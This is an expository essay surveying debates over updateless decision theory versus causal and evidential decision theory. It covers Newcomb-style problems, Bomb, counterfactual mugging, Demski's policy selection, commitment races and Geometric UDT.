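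Wyeth warns that a good design may be useless as advice. The best possible agent might have a completely different brain from ours, and if a flood is coming, the best thing to build may be a boat rather than an agent. In Newcomb's problem, he would take one box because he might be the predictor's simulation. If he knew he was real, he would take both, although he would still design an agent to take one.

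Abram Demski, who works on theories of agency, attributes a similar view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann. On this view, UDT ranks policies by the standard that EDT uses to rank actions. Which policy is best and which action is best are different questions, so it is not surprising that they get different answers.

William MacAskill develops the reconciling view furthest in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He separates a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act was right, from a decision procedure, which people follow to act well. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows good rules of thumb. MacAskill proposes global CDT, which evaluates acts, characters, rules and anything else by their causal effects. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can be the right act even when the right sort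 of person to be is one who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell who cooperates and treat them better. MacAskill argues that nothing here is both rational and irrational, because the act and the disposition are separate things.

But global CDT does not reproduce all the recommendations of updateless choice. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent first hears of Omega's offer after the coin has landed tails. From then on, a disposition to pay can only cost the agent $100, so global CDT favours refusing, both as an act and as a disposition. An updateless agent pays because it still gives heads a probability of ½. The reconciling view therefore has to specify which probabilities to use when evaluating a policy, as well as whether we are evaluating a policy or an act.

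### Bomb

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT and claim that its followers get more utility. MacAskill replies that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires someone who is certain of each option's outcome to choose the option with the highest payoff.

In his example, a person must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her choice and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and told her in a note that the prediction was Right. She is alone in the universe and will never face another prediction. CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 for Right, whereas FDT recommends taking Left.

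Suppose burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars. The policy of taking Left then costs $10⁻²⁴ × D on average, and that of taking Right costs almost exactly $100, so Left is the better policy unless D exceeds 10²⁶. Demski compares somebody who objects to taking Left with a gambler who accepts excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. But the gambler can no longer withdraw the bet, while the person looking at the bomb can still take Right.

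Commenters on MacAskill's post noticed that the example does not specify what the simulation sees. If it also sees a bomb, a person who sees one and expects to take Left should conclude that she is almost certainly the simulation, because a real person with her policy would almost never see one. She can then take Left on causal grounds. A person who expects to take Right cannot draw the same conclusion, because both she and her simulation would see a bomb. MacAskill can exclude this reasoning by stipulating that she knows she is real. The example then tests whether she should care about the average result of a policy when she knows the result of each act.

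MacAskill also objects to using the prior as the standard. Suppose someone thought she would probably prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He thinks that if she maximised expected utility by her prior, she would order avocado. In a reply under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski points out that a policy can depend on what she tasted. If her prior gave a 60 per cent chance to preferring avocado, and eating the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0, then always choosing avocado has an expected utility of 0.6, while choosing whichever she turns out to prefer has an expected utility of 1. Demski's point answers the sandwich example but not Bomb, where updating and following the best policy lead to different acts.

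### Which links count

Several of MacAskill's other objections concern FDT's account of which events vary with a decision. A predictor need not compute anything like the agent's decision function. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, somebody could predict an agent's choice better than chance by knowing only where the agent comes from. FDT would then seem to recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggests that FDT's defenders could accept this result, but MacAskill thinks the argument for one-boxing never depended on how the predictor works.

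It can also be unclear whether two things compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators give opposite answers if the sign means the same thing on both, but the same answers in different notation if its meaning is reversed. MacAskill concludes that no physical fact settles whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm. Demski concedes that this is a serious problem, but says he still needs facts about whether something runs the agent's algorithm to reason about which copy an agent might be. The causal argument for one-boxing inside a simulation also depends on such facts.

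MacAskill adds that FDT's advice could change abruptly. He describes a series of cases that starts with a simple physical process that influences both the choice and the contents of the box. The process gradually becomes more complicated until it counts as a predictor, and at some point the advice must switch from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski replies that every theory based on expected utility switches its advice at some threshold. But near an ordinary threshold the options have almost the same value, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. If dependence is all or nothing, the options in MacAskill's series are not close in value near the threshold. A defender of FDT would do better to let dependence come in degrees, as Cooper and colleagues do with dependence functions.

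None of these three objections applies to policy-level choice in an ordinary decision tree, because the tree specifies every link between the policy and the outcome. Guaranteed Payoffs does apply there, so it is the most important objection for the relation between the two levels.

### Who does better

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that which agents do better depends on whom one compares. Suppose that someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and that she will never be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because a blackmailer who is good at prediction rarely threatens people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that she can no longer avoid the threat. If ruin is as bad as losing $10,000, refusing is the better policy only if people who would pay are more than 10,000 times as likely to receive the threat as people who would refuse. But among people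 who have received it, those who pay always do better.

Schwarz concedes that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a whole population than selfish followers of CDT. He thinks it fairer to compare how they do across a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them, but he admits that he can't prove this. He also describes "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon gives a million to people it believes are disposed to two-box. He regards this as completely analogous to the original problem, in which the demon favours people disposed to one-box.

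Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. Schwarz objects that a causal theorist would call Newcomb's problem unfair by this standard, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

Schwarz's Procreation example is meant to show that FDT can do worse than CDT even when no one singles out FDT's followers. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended remaining childless, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having children. A CDT follower with the same father also exists, but can stay childless and happy. Defenders of FDT reply that the CDT agent in this comparison benefits from having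 an FDT father. If fathers and sons always follow the same theory, most CDT agents are never born.

Schwarz thinks agents can resist blackmail or cooperate with their twins by having different preferences, without a new decision rule. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners who stay silent serve one year each, and two who confess serve five each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. A prisoner who cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own will try to minimise the total. If the twin is silent, silence gives a total of 2 years instead of 10. If the twin confesses, both choices give 10, so silence is never worse. A proud person may likewise prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent with such preferences. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem practically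 never arises.

### Rationality at a single moment

The philosophers Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss offer a more principled reason to evaluate acts separately. They defend time-slice rationality, the view that what it is rational for a person to think or do at a given time depends only on her mental state at that time. Hedden adds that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. On this view, she is not bound today by the plan she made yesterday. If a series of rational choices leaves her worse off, she is like the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, whose individually rational choices leave them all worse off.

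Time-slice rationality holds that only an agent's present mental state matters to what it should do. This conflicts with resolute choice, which requires a person to carry out a plan because she adopted it earlier. It does not clearly conflict with updateless choice, because an updateless agent can work out its policy from its prior and its evidence, and both may be part of its present mental state. Time-slice rationality doesn't determine how the agent should combine them, but it undermines one argument for paying Omega, that the agent owes it to an earlier self.

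Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) defend standard decision theory by appealing to what an agent can control. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices. Eve enjoys every slice, but God will expel her from Eden if she eats infinitely many. No single slice can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she has a reason to eat each slice and ends up eating them all. If she could bind herself in advance, she would stop after a finite number. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue that if a decision rule leads to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves, the disaster does not count against the rule.

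Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence and shows that it has surprising implications for other debates. The defence also applies to Sleeping Beauty. The causal halfer who loses money by accepting the $1.10 bet at every waking would bind herself on Sunday to decline it, if she could. By the argument from binding, the Dutch book would then be no evidence against combining CDT with halving. Someone who uses Dutch books to criticise belief rules therefore can't also dismiss every disaster that binding would prevent. Under Meacham's alternative, cohesive decision theory, agents should act as they would have bound themselves to act, so the theory is closely related to updateless choice.

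In *The philosopher's paradox*, Hoefer and Viger (2019) argue that a decision extends beyond a single moment, just as a golf swing needs a follow-through after the ball has left the club. They hold that a rational person's mental states are coherent over time and that this coherence links her choice to the prediction through a common cause, so she should take one box. Hedden would treat any such coherence as a fact about the person that she can use as evidence, not as a requirement of rationality.

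### What counts as a decision problem

Demski opposes the reconciling view because he thinks it misdescribes what a decision problem is. He begins with three stances on what decision theory is for. From the advice stance, it is the study of good advice for someone who already faces a choice. From the design stance, it is about building decision procedures that choose well, which is a natural way to think about artificial agents. From the naturalist stance, it is an attempt to understand agency as a phenomenon we observe in the world.

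An adviser starts from what Demski calls a decision-point, which consists of the agent's subjective state and the actions open to the agent. The subjective state includes the agent's probabilities and utilities, and perhaps its causal beliefs. A decision procedure is a function from decision-points to actions. Demski defines a decision problem as a function from decision procedures to outcomes, which may involve chance. The outcome can depend on the actions the procedure gives at one or more decision-points, but not on the procedure's code.

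He applies this definition to Transparent Newcomb, the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The problem first runs the procedure at a decision-point where the large box is full, and the predictor fills that box only if the procedure would leave the small one. The problem then runs the procedure again with the actual contents and pays out accordingly. A one-boxing procedure does better, because a procedure that takes both boxes is given a full large box only in the predictor's hypothetical.

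Smoking Lesion seems similar at first. A genetic lesion gives people cancer and makes them more likely to smoke, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, calls such cases the most famous attempt to find more realistic Newcomb problems with clearer intuitions. The problem has the same structure as the kitten and the parasite, so we can reuse those numbers, with 1 for the pleasure of smoking and −10 for cancer. Half the population has the lesion, but 80 per cent of smokers and only 20 per cent of abstainers do. As before, an evidential agent abstains and a causal agent smokes.

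Demski objects that the figures can't be true of either agent. If everybody followed CDT, everybody would smoke, and half of the smokers would have the lesion, not 80 per cent. If everybody followed EDT using these figures, everybody would abstain, and half of the abstainers would have it, not 20 per cent. Suppose instead that an evidential agent has accurate figures and occasionally does the opposite of what it chose, equally often with and without the lesion. Smoking is then worth 1 − 5 = −4 and abstaining −5, so it smokes too. In this version, CDT and EDT disagree only if we misinform the agent about itself.

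The design stance does not by itself refute the reconciling view. MacAskill can agree that a designer should choose the procedure that does best in Transparent Newcomb, and still hold that the procedure's act is wrong for somebody who sees a full box. Demski's definition helps instead to decide whether an example gives us a fair reason to criticise a decision theory. In a comment on MacAskill's post, Demski argues that nobody should pose a decision problem without a way of predictably putting agents into it. Bomb passes this test because the predictor occasionally makes mistakes, but a designer would also count all the runs in which the predictor is right.

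### Two kinds of calibration

To separate Transparent Newcomb from Smoking Lesion, Demski requires the agent's beliefs to be calibrated, meaning they match what happens. He considers two versions of this requirement.

Observation calibration treats the problem as a memoryless environment. When the problem gives the procedure an observation, the probabilities in the subjective state it supplies must match those of the worlds the problem produces, conditional on that observation. If the observation never occurs in those worlds, the requirement does not apply. Transparent Newcomb meets this condition for every procedure. With a one-boxing procedure, the box is full whenever the agent sees it full. With a two-boxing procedure, the box is never full, so the requirement does not apply to seeing a full box. Smoking Lesion fails the condition for CDT because the agent's beliefs about smokers do not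 match the behaviour of CDT agents.

The exemption for observations that never occur helps updateless choice. When the predictor consults a two-boxing procedure, it gives the procedure a subjective state in which the box is certainly full, although the box is empty and will remain so. Given that belief, taking both boxes is the right response. Demski thinks it unfair to misinform an agent about its problem and still expect the right answer. An updating agent can object to the predictor's hypothetical on the same grounds.

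Subjective-state calibration removes this complaint. It requires the agent's beliefs to match the whole distribution of situations in which it chooses, including hypothetical ones. The agent now knows only that the box appears to be full, and must consider that it may exist only in the predictor's imagination. A causal agent that expects to take one box faces two such situations in every run, one imagined and one real, so it gives each a probability of ½. As in the simulation argument for the ordinary Newcomb problem, this gives it a reason to take one box, which here has an expected gain of $499,000 over taking both.

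A causal agent that expects to take both boxes knows that it sees an apparently full box only when the predictor is imagining it. Taking one box would then gain it $1,000,000, so it can't keep to its policy of taking both. An agent that updates can therefore also take one box if its beliefs are accurate, and the example no longer shows that updating is a mistake.

Demski prefers observation calibration because he thinks it covers more problems. Subjective-state calibration requires a rule for self-locating belief, such as thirding or halving, which he would rather not build into the definition. It is also sensitive to things that don't affect the outcome. If the predictor imagines the agent 98 more times without acting on the results, a one-boxing agent's probability of being real falls from 1/2 to 1/100 and its expected gain falls to $9,980, although it should still take one box. Demski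 shows how to recast nearly all problems that use subjective-state calibration as problems that use observation calibration. He doubts that the reverse is possible without restricting what predictors can do, but he is not certain.

Covering more problems is an advantage only if an agent should do well on the additional ones. In some of these, a predictor evaluates how an agent would respond to something the agent will never see, without creating anyone who could wonder whether they are real. Demski also scores a procedure by its average result over the whole problem. By that standard, an updateless agent does better, because refusing Omega loses $4,950 on average. The dispute is over whether somebody who knows that the coin landed tails should care about this average. The result therefore gives a reason to choose updatelessly only to those who already accept Demski's standard. To apply the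 standard, an updateless agent also needs a prior, which the problem does not supply.

### Lewis on agents who don't know themselves

David Lewis had already argued against requiring accurate self-knowledge. Defenders of EDT who use the tickle defence say that a smoker with the lesion would notice an urge to smoke, and that once she knows about the urge, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Lewis agreed that Newcomb problems don't arise for fully rational agents, if being rational includes knowing oneself. But he thought that decision theory should also identify the rational choice for people who are only partly rational.

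Demski replies that Lewis is thinking as an adviser, whereas a designer has no reason to build an agent with false beliefs about itself. He adds that an agent without insight into its own mind can still learn from experience how it tends to behave. He concedes that calibration is often unrealistic, since learning does not always make beliefs accurate, and he would eventually like to replace it with guarantees about what an agent can learn.

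This leaves Lewis's question open for humans. Someone who has smoked for years and is unsure why may ask whether she should stop, and it would be odd to reply that her problem cannot arise. Schwarz thinks it unimportant whether Newcomb problems could easily arise in a world like ours, as long as we clearly understand what they would involve. Demski's requirement is better as a test of whether an example shows that a procedure performs badly than as a limit on who can ask for advice. Demski takes a procedure's failure to fit a problem as a good sign in most cases, but does not think it always counts in the procedure's favour.

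### When several decisions belong to one agent

Demski's main argument against the reconciling view comes from the naturalist stance. An agent found in nature has many parts that serve a common purpose. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, and a heart pumps blood. These parts generally do not work against one another. Demski thinks the same is true of an agent's decisions, and that good advice should not set them against each other. An action theory does this if it recommends actions that undo what the best policy would achieve.

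To make this precise, he suggests that a procedure should be Pareto-optimal across all the decision-points in a problem where it is used, meaning that no alternative would be better from one decision-point without being worse from another. In the symmetric version of counterfactual mugging, an agent that always pays does better than one that always refuses, whichever way the coin lands, so always refusing fails the test.

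In the original version, the test does not require payment, because neither policy is better from both points of view. After tails, the agent would rather keep its $100, but after heads it would rather have been the sort that pays on tails. Similarly, in Bomb, somebody who sees the bomb does better by taking Right, while somebody who sees no bomb has benefited from a policy of taking Left. The principle that decisions should not conflict therefore favours updateless choice only where everyone gains from it. To justify payment in the original version, one has to assume that the agent after tails cares about what would have happened after heads.

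Demski proposes to represent this as uncertainty about what the agent values. The agent divides the possible worlds into groups and evaluates policies separately for each group. If heads and tails belong to one group, it averages over them and pays Omega, as UDT recommends. If they belong to different groups, it may refuse, because it may care only about the world it is in. Demski says the proposal is not completely worked out. It also requires him to concede much to his opponents, since it allows an agent to share a purpose with its other decision-points and still refuse Omega.

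In the discussion under MacAskill's post, a defender of updateless choice concedes that a version of Bomb is a successful objection to applying the theory to humans, as opposed to AI systems. Humans seem to care especially about what happens to themselves here and now, and the person who sees the bomb may care little about counterparts who never saw it. Hedden's view also allows for this conflict, since he sees nothing irrational in a person's choices at different times working against each other.

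### What remains in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about the word "rational". Some defenders of the reconciling view propose calling updateless choice "commitment theory" and leaving "decision theory" to those who evaluate acts. They recommend that people commit, as early as possible, to doing whatever they would have wanted to commit to. MacAskill could agree that such a commitment is worth making and still call the resulting act irrational. If both sides expect the same behaviour from a person and recommend the same training for her, the label makes no practical difference.

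But CDT supports this commitment only where it can influence later predictions, so a causal agent has no reason to extend it to a predictor that examined the agent before it committed. Demski argues that causal and evidential agents would often choose to install FDT for future problems, while an FDT agent would keep its own theory. A causal agent would install only something close to FDT, because it would make an exception for predictions already made. The two sides therefore disagree about what such an agent should do when it meets an old prediction, not just about what to call the right choice.

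One could also add an axiom requiring action-by-action choice to lead to the same behaviour as choosing a whole policy. The standard axioms for CDT appear to allow an agent to rank policies one way and act another way. The new axiom would rule this out, and somebody who thinks the person facing the bomb should take Right could reject it for that reason. A defender of the updateless policy has to tell the person facing the bomb to take Left, even though she can see what each box contains and may never have committed herself to anything.

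## Which prior an updateless agent should act on

Suppose an agent's prior gives 1 per cent to world A and 99 per cent to world B. The agent now knows for certain that it is in B, where somebody asks it for $100. In A, a reliable predictor would have given it $20,000 if it is the sort of agent that pays in B. By the prior, a policy of paying is worth

0.01 × $20,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $101,

so an updateless agent pays, although it is certain that it will never receive the $20,000.

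If A's prior probability had been only 0.1 per cent, the same policy would have been worth −$79.90 and the agent would have refused. The agent refuses whenever that probability is below about 0.5 per cent. Two updateless agents can therefore agree completely about the world they live in and still act differently, because they started with different probabilities for a world that both now know isn't theirs.

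For agents that update, differences between priors matter less as evidence comes in. Suppose two agents start with probabilities of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent for world A, then receive evidence that is 1,000 times as likely in world B. Their probabilities for A fall to about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and few practical decisions depend on the difference. An updateless agent never replaces its prior, so any error in it remains, and the error matters when the agent's behaviour in one world affects what it gets in another.

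*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) points out that the usual examples hide this difficulty, because whoever describes the problem also supplies a suitable prior. A real agent has to find out what problem it faces, so it needs a broad prior. One candidate is the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some probability to every world a computer program could generate.

A broad prior also includes some strange worlds. Demski imagines a Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy everywhere else is to update. If an updateless agent's prior gives this world a probability of 50 per cent, the agent refuses counterfactual mugging on Earth to earn the lizards' reward, even after learning that it isn't in Lizard World. The agent needs a broad prior to learn, but the strange worlds in that prior may stop it from acting on what it has learned.

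### Who gains from ignoring evidence

Demski distinguishes two types of updateless reasoning by who receives the benefit. His example of the first type is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out in general terms how the agent chooses. The agent can simulate the predictor and learn whether the opaque box is full. If it uses this result, it takes both boxes whatever it finds, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. If it ignores the result and takes only the opaque box, it gets $1,000,000.

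Demski calls this "all-upside" updatelessness, because the agent that ignores the result is also the one that gets the money. The deal between A and B is "mixed-upside", because the agent in B pays for a benefit that only its counterpart in A could receive. He thinks a decision theory could handle all-upside cases without accepting mixed-upside ones, but the reverse is unlikely.

The argument that updateless agents end up richer is strongest in all-upside cases, because an observer can count the money without knowing anyone's prior. A causal theorist can still raise the usual objection to one-boxing. In mixed-upside cases, agents who pay are richer only on average across worlds, weighted by the prior. If assigning 1 per cent to A was a mistake, the argument gives the agent in B no reason to pay.

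Repetition can turn a mixed-upside case into something close to an all-upside one. If Omega tosses a new fair coin for each of 100 offers, an agent that always pays gains $495,000 on average over its own lifetime. Demski asks what should happen if Omega instead returns every week with the same coin, which landed tails. Under the prior, paying is the better choice every week for the same reason as in the first week, so an updateless agent pays forever. After 100 weeks it has lost $10,000 and has no winnings from other tosses to offset the loss. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay at first would feel foolish by then.

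### Being updateless about mathematics

Omega could use the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, and ask for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives odd and even equal probability, so it favours a policy of paying. To follow this policy after calculating the digit, it must keep using its earlier probabilities.

Those probabilities are much harder to choose than the probabilities for a coin. Heads and tails are both consistent possibilities, but only one value of the digit is consistent with the definition of π. The agent therefore needs a prior that treats impossible values as possible. If the prior is neutral about all of mathematics, the agent can't work out that 0.01 × $20,000 is more than 0.99 × $100, so it can't compare policies. If the prior includes enough arithmetic for planning, the agent has already updated on some facts that Omega might use.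 In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai lists this among the open problems and says it is unclear how to make the most obvious form of logical updatelessness work.

One proposal is to update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, but in Agent Simulates Predictor it would use its simulation of the predictor and get $999,000 less than it could have. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, also doubts there is a sharp line between calculation and observation.

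### Choosing a policy after a little thought

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a compromise based on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a market in which programs bet on which statements will turn out to be true, and the prices serve as probabilities. Pₙ denotes its probabilities at stage n.

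The agent first runs the inductor only to an early stage f(n), which is much smaller than n. Each policy π that it considers is a program that takes the later probabilities Pₙ as input and returns an action. The agent uses the early probabilities to choose

π* = the policy with the highest E[U | the agent adopts π].

The agent occasionally picks a policy at random to learn what the other policies lead to. It then runs the inductor to stage n and performs the action π*(Pₙ). If n is a million and f(n) = log₂ n, the agent chooses its policy at about stage 20. It still uses what it learns by stage one million, but only as that policy prescribes.

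If the digit of π is too hard to calculate by stage f(n), the agent adopts a policy of paying Omega. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a predictor with enough computing power to reproduce the early stage can see which policy the agent picks, so the agent picks one-boxing.

An agent that selects policies also resists a form of blackmail. A reliable predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster has struck, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. An agent that follows EDT pays, because paying is evidence that there is no disaster. Suppose the disaster has a probability of 1 per cent. An agent whose policy is to pay then gets the letter 99 per cent of the time and loses $990 on average. Its risk of disaster is still 1 per cent, so an agent that selects policies ignores the letter.

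Demski calls his method "a dirty trick", mainly because it gives no guidance on how to choose f. An earlier stage keeps the agent neutral about more facts, but its beliefs are cruder, so the agent may choose a foolish policy. In a comment, Richard Ngo suggests adding another stage that uses an even earlier state of the inductor to decide how to use the early one. Soto replies that this protects the agent's neutrality further but bases the first decision on even less knowledge. Soto concludes that no general rule can identify a state that has learned enough but not too much.

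In another of Demski's examples, a creator builds an agent only if it would predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than never exist. It chooses to plant if it picks its policy before it knows that it exists, but policy selection gives it no reason to plant if its initial information already implies its existence.

Demski thinks that no choice of f helps in a problem called Troll Bridge, as long as f keeps growing. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 5, but if the agent crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and crossing is worth 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing is worth 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, so crossing really would be worth 0. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. The agent therefore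 concludes that crossing is worth 0, and it stays put except when experimenting. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment.

Even when the method works, the agent can't keep thinking about which policy to follow once it has picked one. In a later post, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski adds that UDT lacks the concepts needed for coordination between several agents and connects this to its difficulties with logical uncertainty.

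### Learning and commitment

Soto considers the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 0 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, and −10 for a crash. A driver who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this can go straight and rely on her to swerve. If she commits to going straight and he finds out in time, he does better by swerving.

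Now suppose both drivers' priors give a 95 per cent chance that the other will yield to a commitment. Committing then has an expected value of −0.5, compared with −1 for being the one who swerves, so both commit and each gets −10. Each driver also has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other, because she might discover that he has already committed, and then her best response would be to swerve. Theorists call this a commitment race.

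Soto concludes that learning trades off against commitment. Learning helps an agent fit its actions to its circumstances, but it also lets others steer the agent by controlling what it learns. An agent can be partially updateless, updating on some facts and not others, but it still has to decide which facts to update on. It can't solve this by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because others can exploit that decision if it depends on what the agent has learned, and if it doesn't, the agent is simply being updateless.

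The problem is easy to solve when an agent knows exactly how a fact will be useful. If it will need the digit of π only to answer a quiz question, it can plan to calculate the digit for the quiz and ignore it everywhere else. But agents usually don't know in advance which situations they will face. Soto argues against the hope that future superintelligent AI systems will avoid conflict simply by being updateless. He thinks it unlikely that most of them would adopt the same degree of updatelessness.

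Yudkowsky replies that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because its policy can specify how to respond to whatever it learns. Soto agrees, but points out that whether the agent adopts such a policy depends on its prior. Suppose an updateless driver is playing Chicken against either an accurate predictor, who swerves if he foresees that she will go straight regardless, or a reckless driver, who never swerves. If c is her prior probability that he is reckless, always going straight is worth −10c. A policy of swerving when she sees him go straight is worth −1, because the predictor foresees that she will swerve and goes straight, as the reckless driver does. She therefore adopts this responsive policy only if c is above 1/10.

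More generally, learning from a fact is better under the prior when the expected benefit of better-informed actions exceeds the expected loss to those who exploit the agent's response. If nobody reacts to the policy, there is no such loss, and learning from free information can't reduce the policy's expected value. Yudkowsky's reply therefore answers the charge that updateless agents must fear information, but it doesn't help a driver whose prior puts c at 5 per cent when most drivers are reckless.

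### Revising the prior

Her prior may also leave out reckless drivers. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies agents that become aware of possibilities they had never considered. A closed-minded agent keeps its original plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the best policy still available under that prior.

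Suppose a driver named Alice plans always to go straight, because she expects any opponent to foresee this and swerve. When her opponent goes straight, it occurs to her that he might be reckless. If she decides that she should have given that possibility a probability of ½ from the start, going straight is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

But an accurate predictor can exploit her open-mindedness. He goes straight to make her think of reckless drivers, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by sticking to her plan. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid this kind of exploitation while following the best policy under its revised prior. They prefer to accept some exploitation, since an agent that rules it out has to drive into reckless drivers.

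In a comment on Demski's 2024 post, one of the proposal's originators says they meant the prior to change only when the agent becomes aware of new possibilities or changes its principles for setting priors. Under that rule, an agent that had always known about A and B would still pay the $100, unless it came to think that 1 per cent had been the wrong prior for A.

Demski considers a stronger condition, Eventual Learning, under which the agent's prior follows its updated beliefs after a delay. Suppose an agent always uses the beliefs it held at a tenth of its present age, and Omega first tells it about the coin in week 10. The agent pays until week 100 and then stops. If Omega tossed a new coin for each offer, the agent would keep paying, because the beliefs it uses would always be older than the latest toss. Demski uses the condition to show what UDT lacks but does not endorse it as a requirement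 of rationality.

Demski also answers an imaginary critic, who says that an updateless agent departs from the locally best action only when its prior gives it a good reason. Demski replies that a reason based on the prior is only good if the prior is. The critic adds that an agent that updates has an incentive to modify itself to stop updating. In 2024 Demski knew of no proof that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged, and he suspected that one with a broad prior would modify itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later sketches basic results about when agents keep their properties over time, for several versions of UDT.

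Demski then asks the critic what prior to give an AI system that already has the right utility function. The critic wants it to have the human prior, but people don't know exactly what that is. If two candidates remained and acting on a mixture of them could lead to catastrophe, the critic would want the system to find out which was right and switch to it. Demski argues that people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they should endorse.

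### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) offers a more definite procedure. Its main example is a machine whose builders think it equally likely that human values favour puppies or rainbows. The machine will learn which within seconds. Filling a world with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Demski also considers "nosy" values, which give puppies or rainbows the same weight in the world where humans have the other values as in the actual world.

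| Policy | Expected value, ordinary values | Expected value, nosy values |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

With ordinary values, an updateless machine acting on its prior chooses the policy of learning what humans want. With nosy values, it makes rainbows even when it knows that humans want puppies.

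Demski treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the machine does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it picks the policy π that maximises the product of their gains over this fallback policy π₀,

Π [Uₕ(π) − Uₕ(π₀)],

where the product runs over the hypotheses h and none of them may lose. With nosy values, the fallback is worth 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis. Always making rainbows would reduce the first figure to 0, so the machine rejects it. No other policy improves both figures, so the machine makes what humans value.

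Trades between the hypotheses are sometimes possible. If puppies were twice as easy to make in the rainbow world, and rainbows twice as easy in the puppy world, the machine would make puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, since that would raise the two figures to 180 and 200.

In the deal at the start, if A and B count as separate hypotheses, the agent refuses to pay, because B would lose $100 and get nothing in return. Geometric UDT therefore rejects mixed-upside deals when the payer and the beneficiary belong to different hypotheses. If A and B belong to a single hypothesis, the agent pays, as it does when Demski puts heads and tails in one group of worlds. Besides having a prior, the agent must therefore decide how to divide it into hypotheses.

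A commenter, cousin_it, objects that if both hypotheses really are nosy, making rainbows is right, because rainbows yield more. Demski replies that the builders' probabilities may represent uncertainty about their true values, and that his procedure protects those values whatever they are. He concedes that the procedure works badly when two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so the product is zero even for a policy that helps every other hypothesis.

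### Dai's doubts

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai writes that he is unsure whether UDT is on the right track. In one of his puzzles, a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal ones meet at random in a Prisoner's Dilemma and can't tell each other apart. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If 99 per cent of the agents are updateless, they do best as a group by cooperating, and they average 2.97. The causal agents defect and average 4.97, so they have no reason to become updateless. A commenter replies that this is not a serious problem for UDT, since it is always an advantage to have others wrongly believe that your choice is correlated with theirs. In the same discussion, Dai still asks on what basis UDT can count as a clear advance if causal agents have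 good reason not to adopt it.

Dai also thinks that UDT assumes agents have no values that refer to themselves, although people seem to have such values. For example, a selfish person who expects Omega to copy her may want the copies to share a prize, but the copy who receives it will want to keep it. UDT also treats different answers to Sleeping Beauty as different preferences about her wakings, and Dai asks where these preferences are supposed to come from.

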